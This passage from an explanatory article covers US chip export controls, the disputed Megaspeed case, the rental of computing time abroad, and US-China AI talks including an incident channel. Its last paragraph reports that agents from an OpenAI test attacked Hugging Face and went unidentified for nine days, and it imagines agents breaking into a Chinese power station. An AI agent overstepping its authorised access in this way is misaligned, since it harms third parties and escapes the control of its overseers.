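In the disputed case, Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *The New York Times* reported that Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The newspaper also reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese asset. Huang told Congress that he had not known about this or about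 any diversion of chips by Megaspeed.

On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its list of restricted buyers. The facts remain in dispute, but the case fits the concern about regulatory capture, because the regulator's investigators were dealing with the country's most important chip company while political leaders were promoting its exports. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions.

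Chinese developers could use restricted chips without owning them by renting computing time in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department did not address this until 16 November 2026, when it issued an interim rule. Checks on a chip's location cannot detect these rentals, because the chip stays where its owner declared it. The data centre's operator has to find out who the customer is, and may lose money if it checks thoroughly. Some members of Congress want the annual defence bill to permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them.

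### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Kupor argued in October that slowing American AI development would not stop America's adversaries from advancing theirs. An agreement with China could answer that objection, but the two governments have agreed on little that either could verify. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections, and both governments already had strong reasons to keep humans in control.

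After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The announcements provide for discussion but set no limits on chips, training or models. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would strengthen the American position if Washington later wanted a treaty, though they would also give China more reason to build its own chips, which would reduce its need for a treaty.

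An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American company's test broke into a Chinese power station, American officials could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But first they would have to know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that the agents were probably its own.
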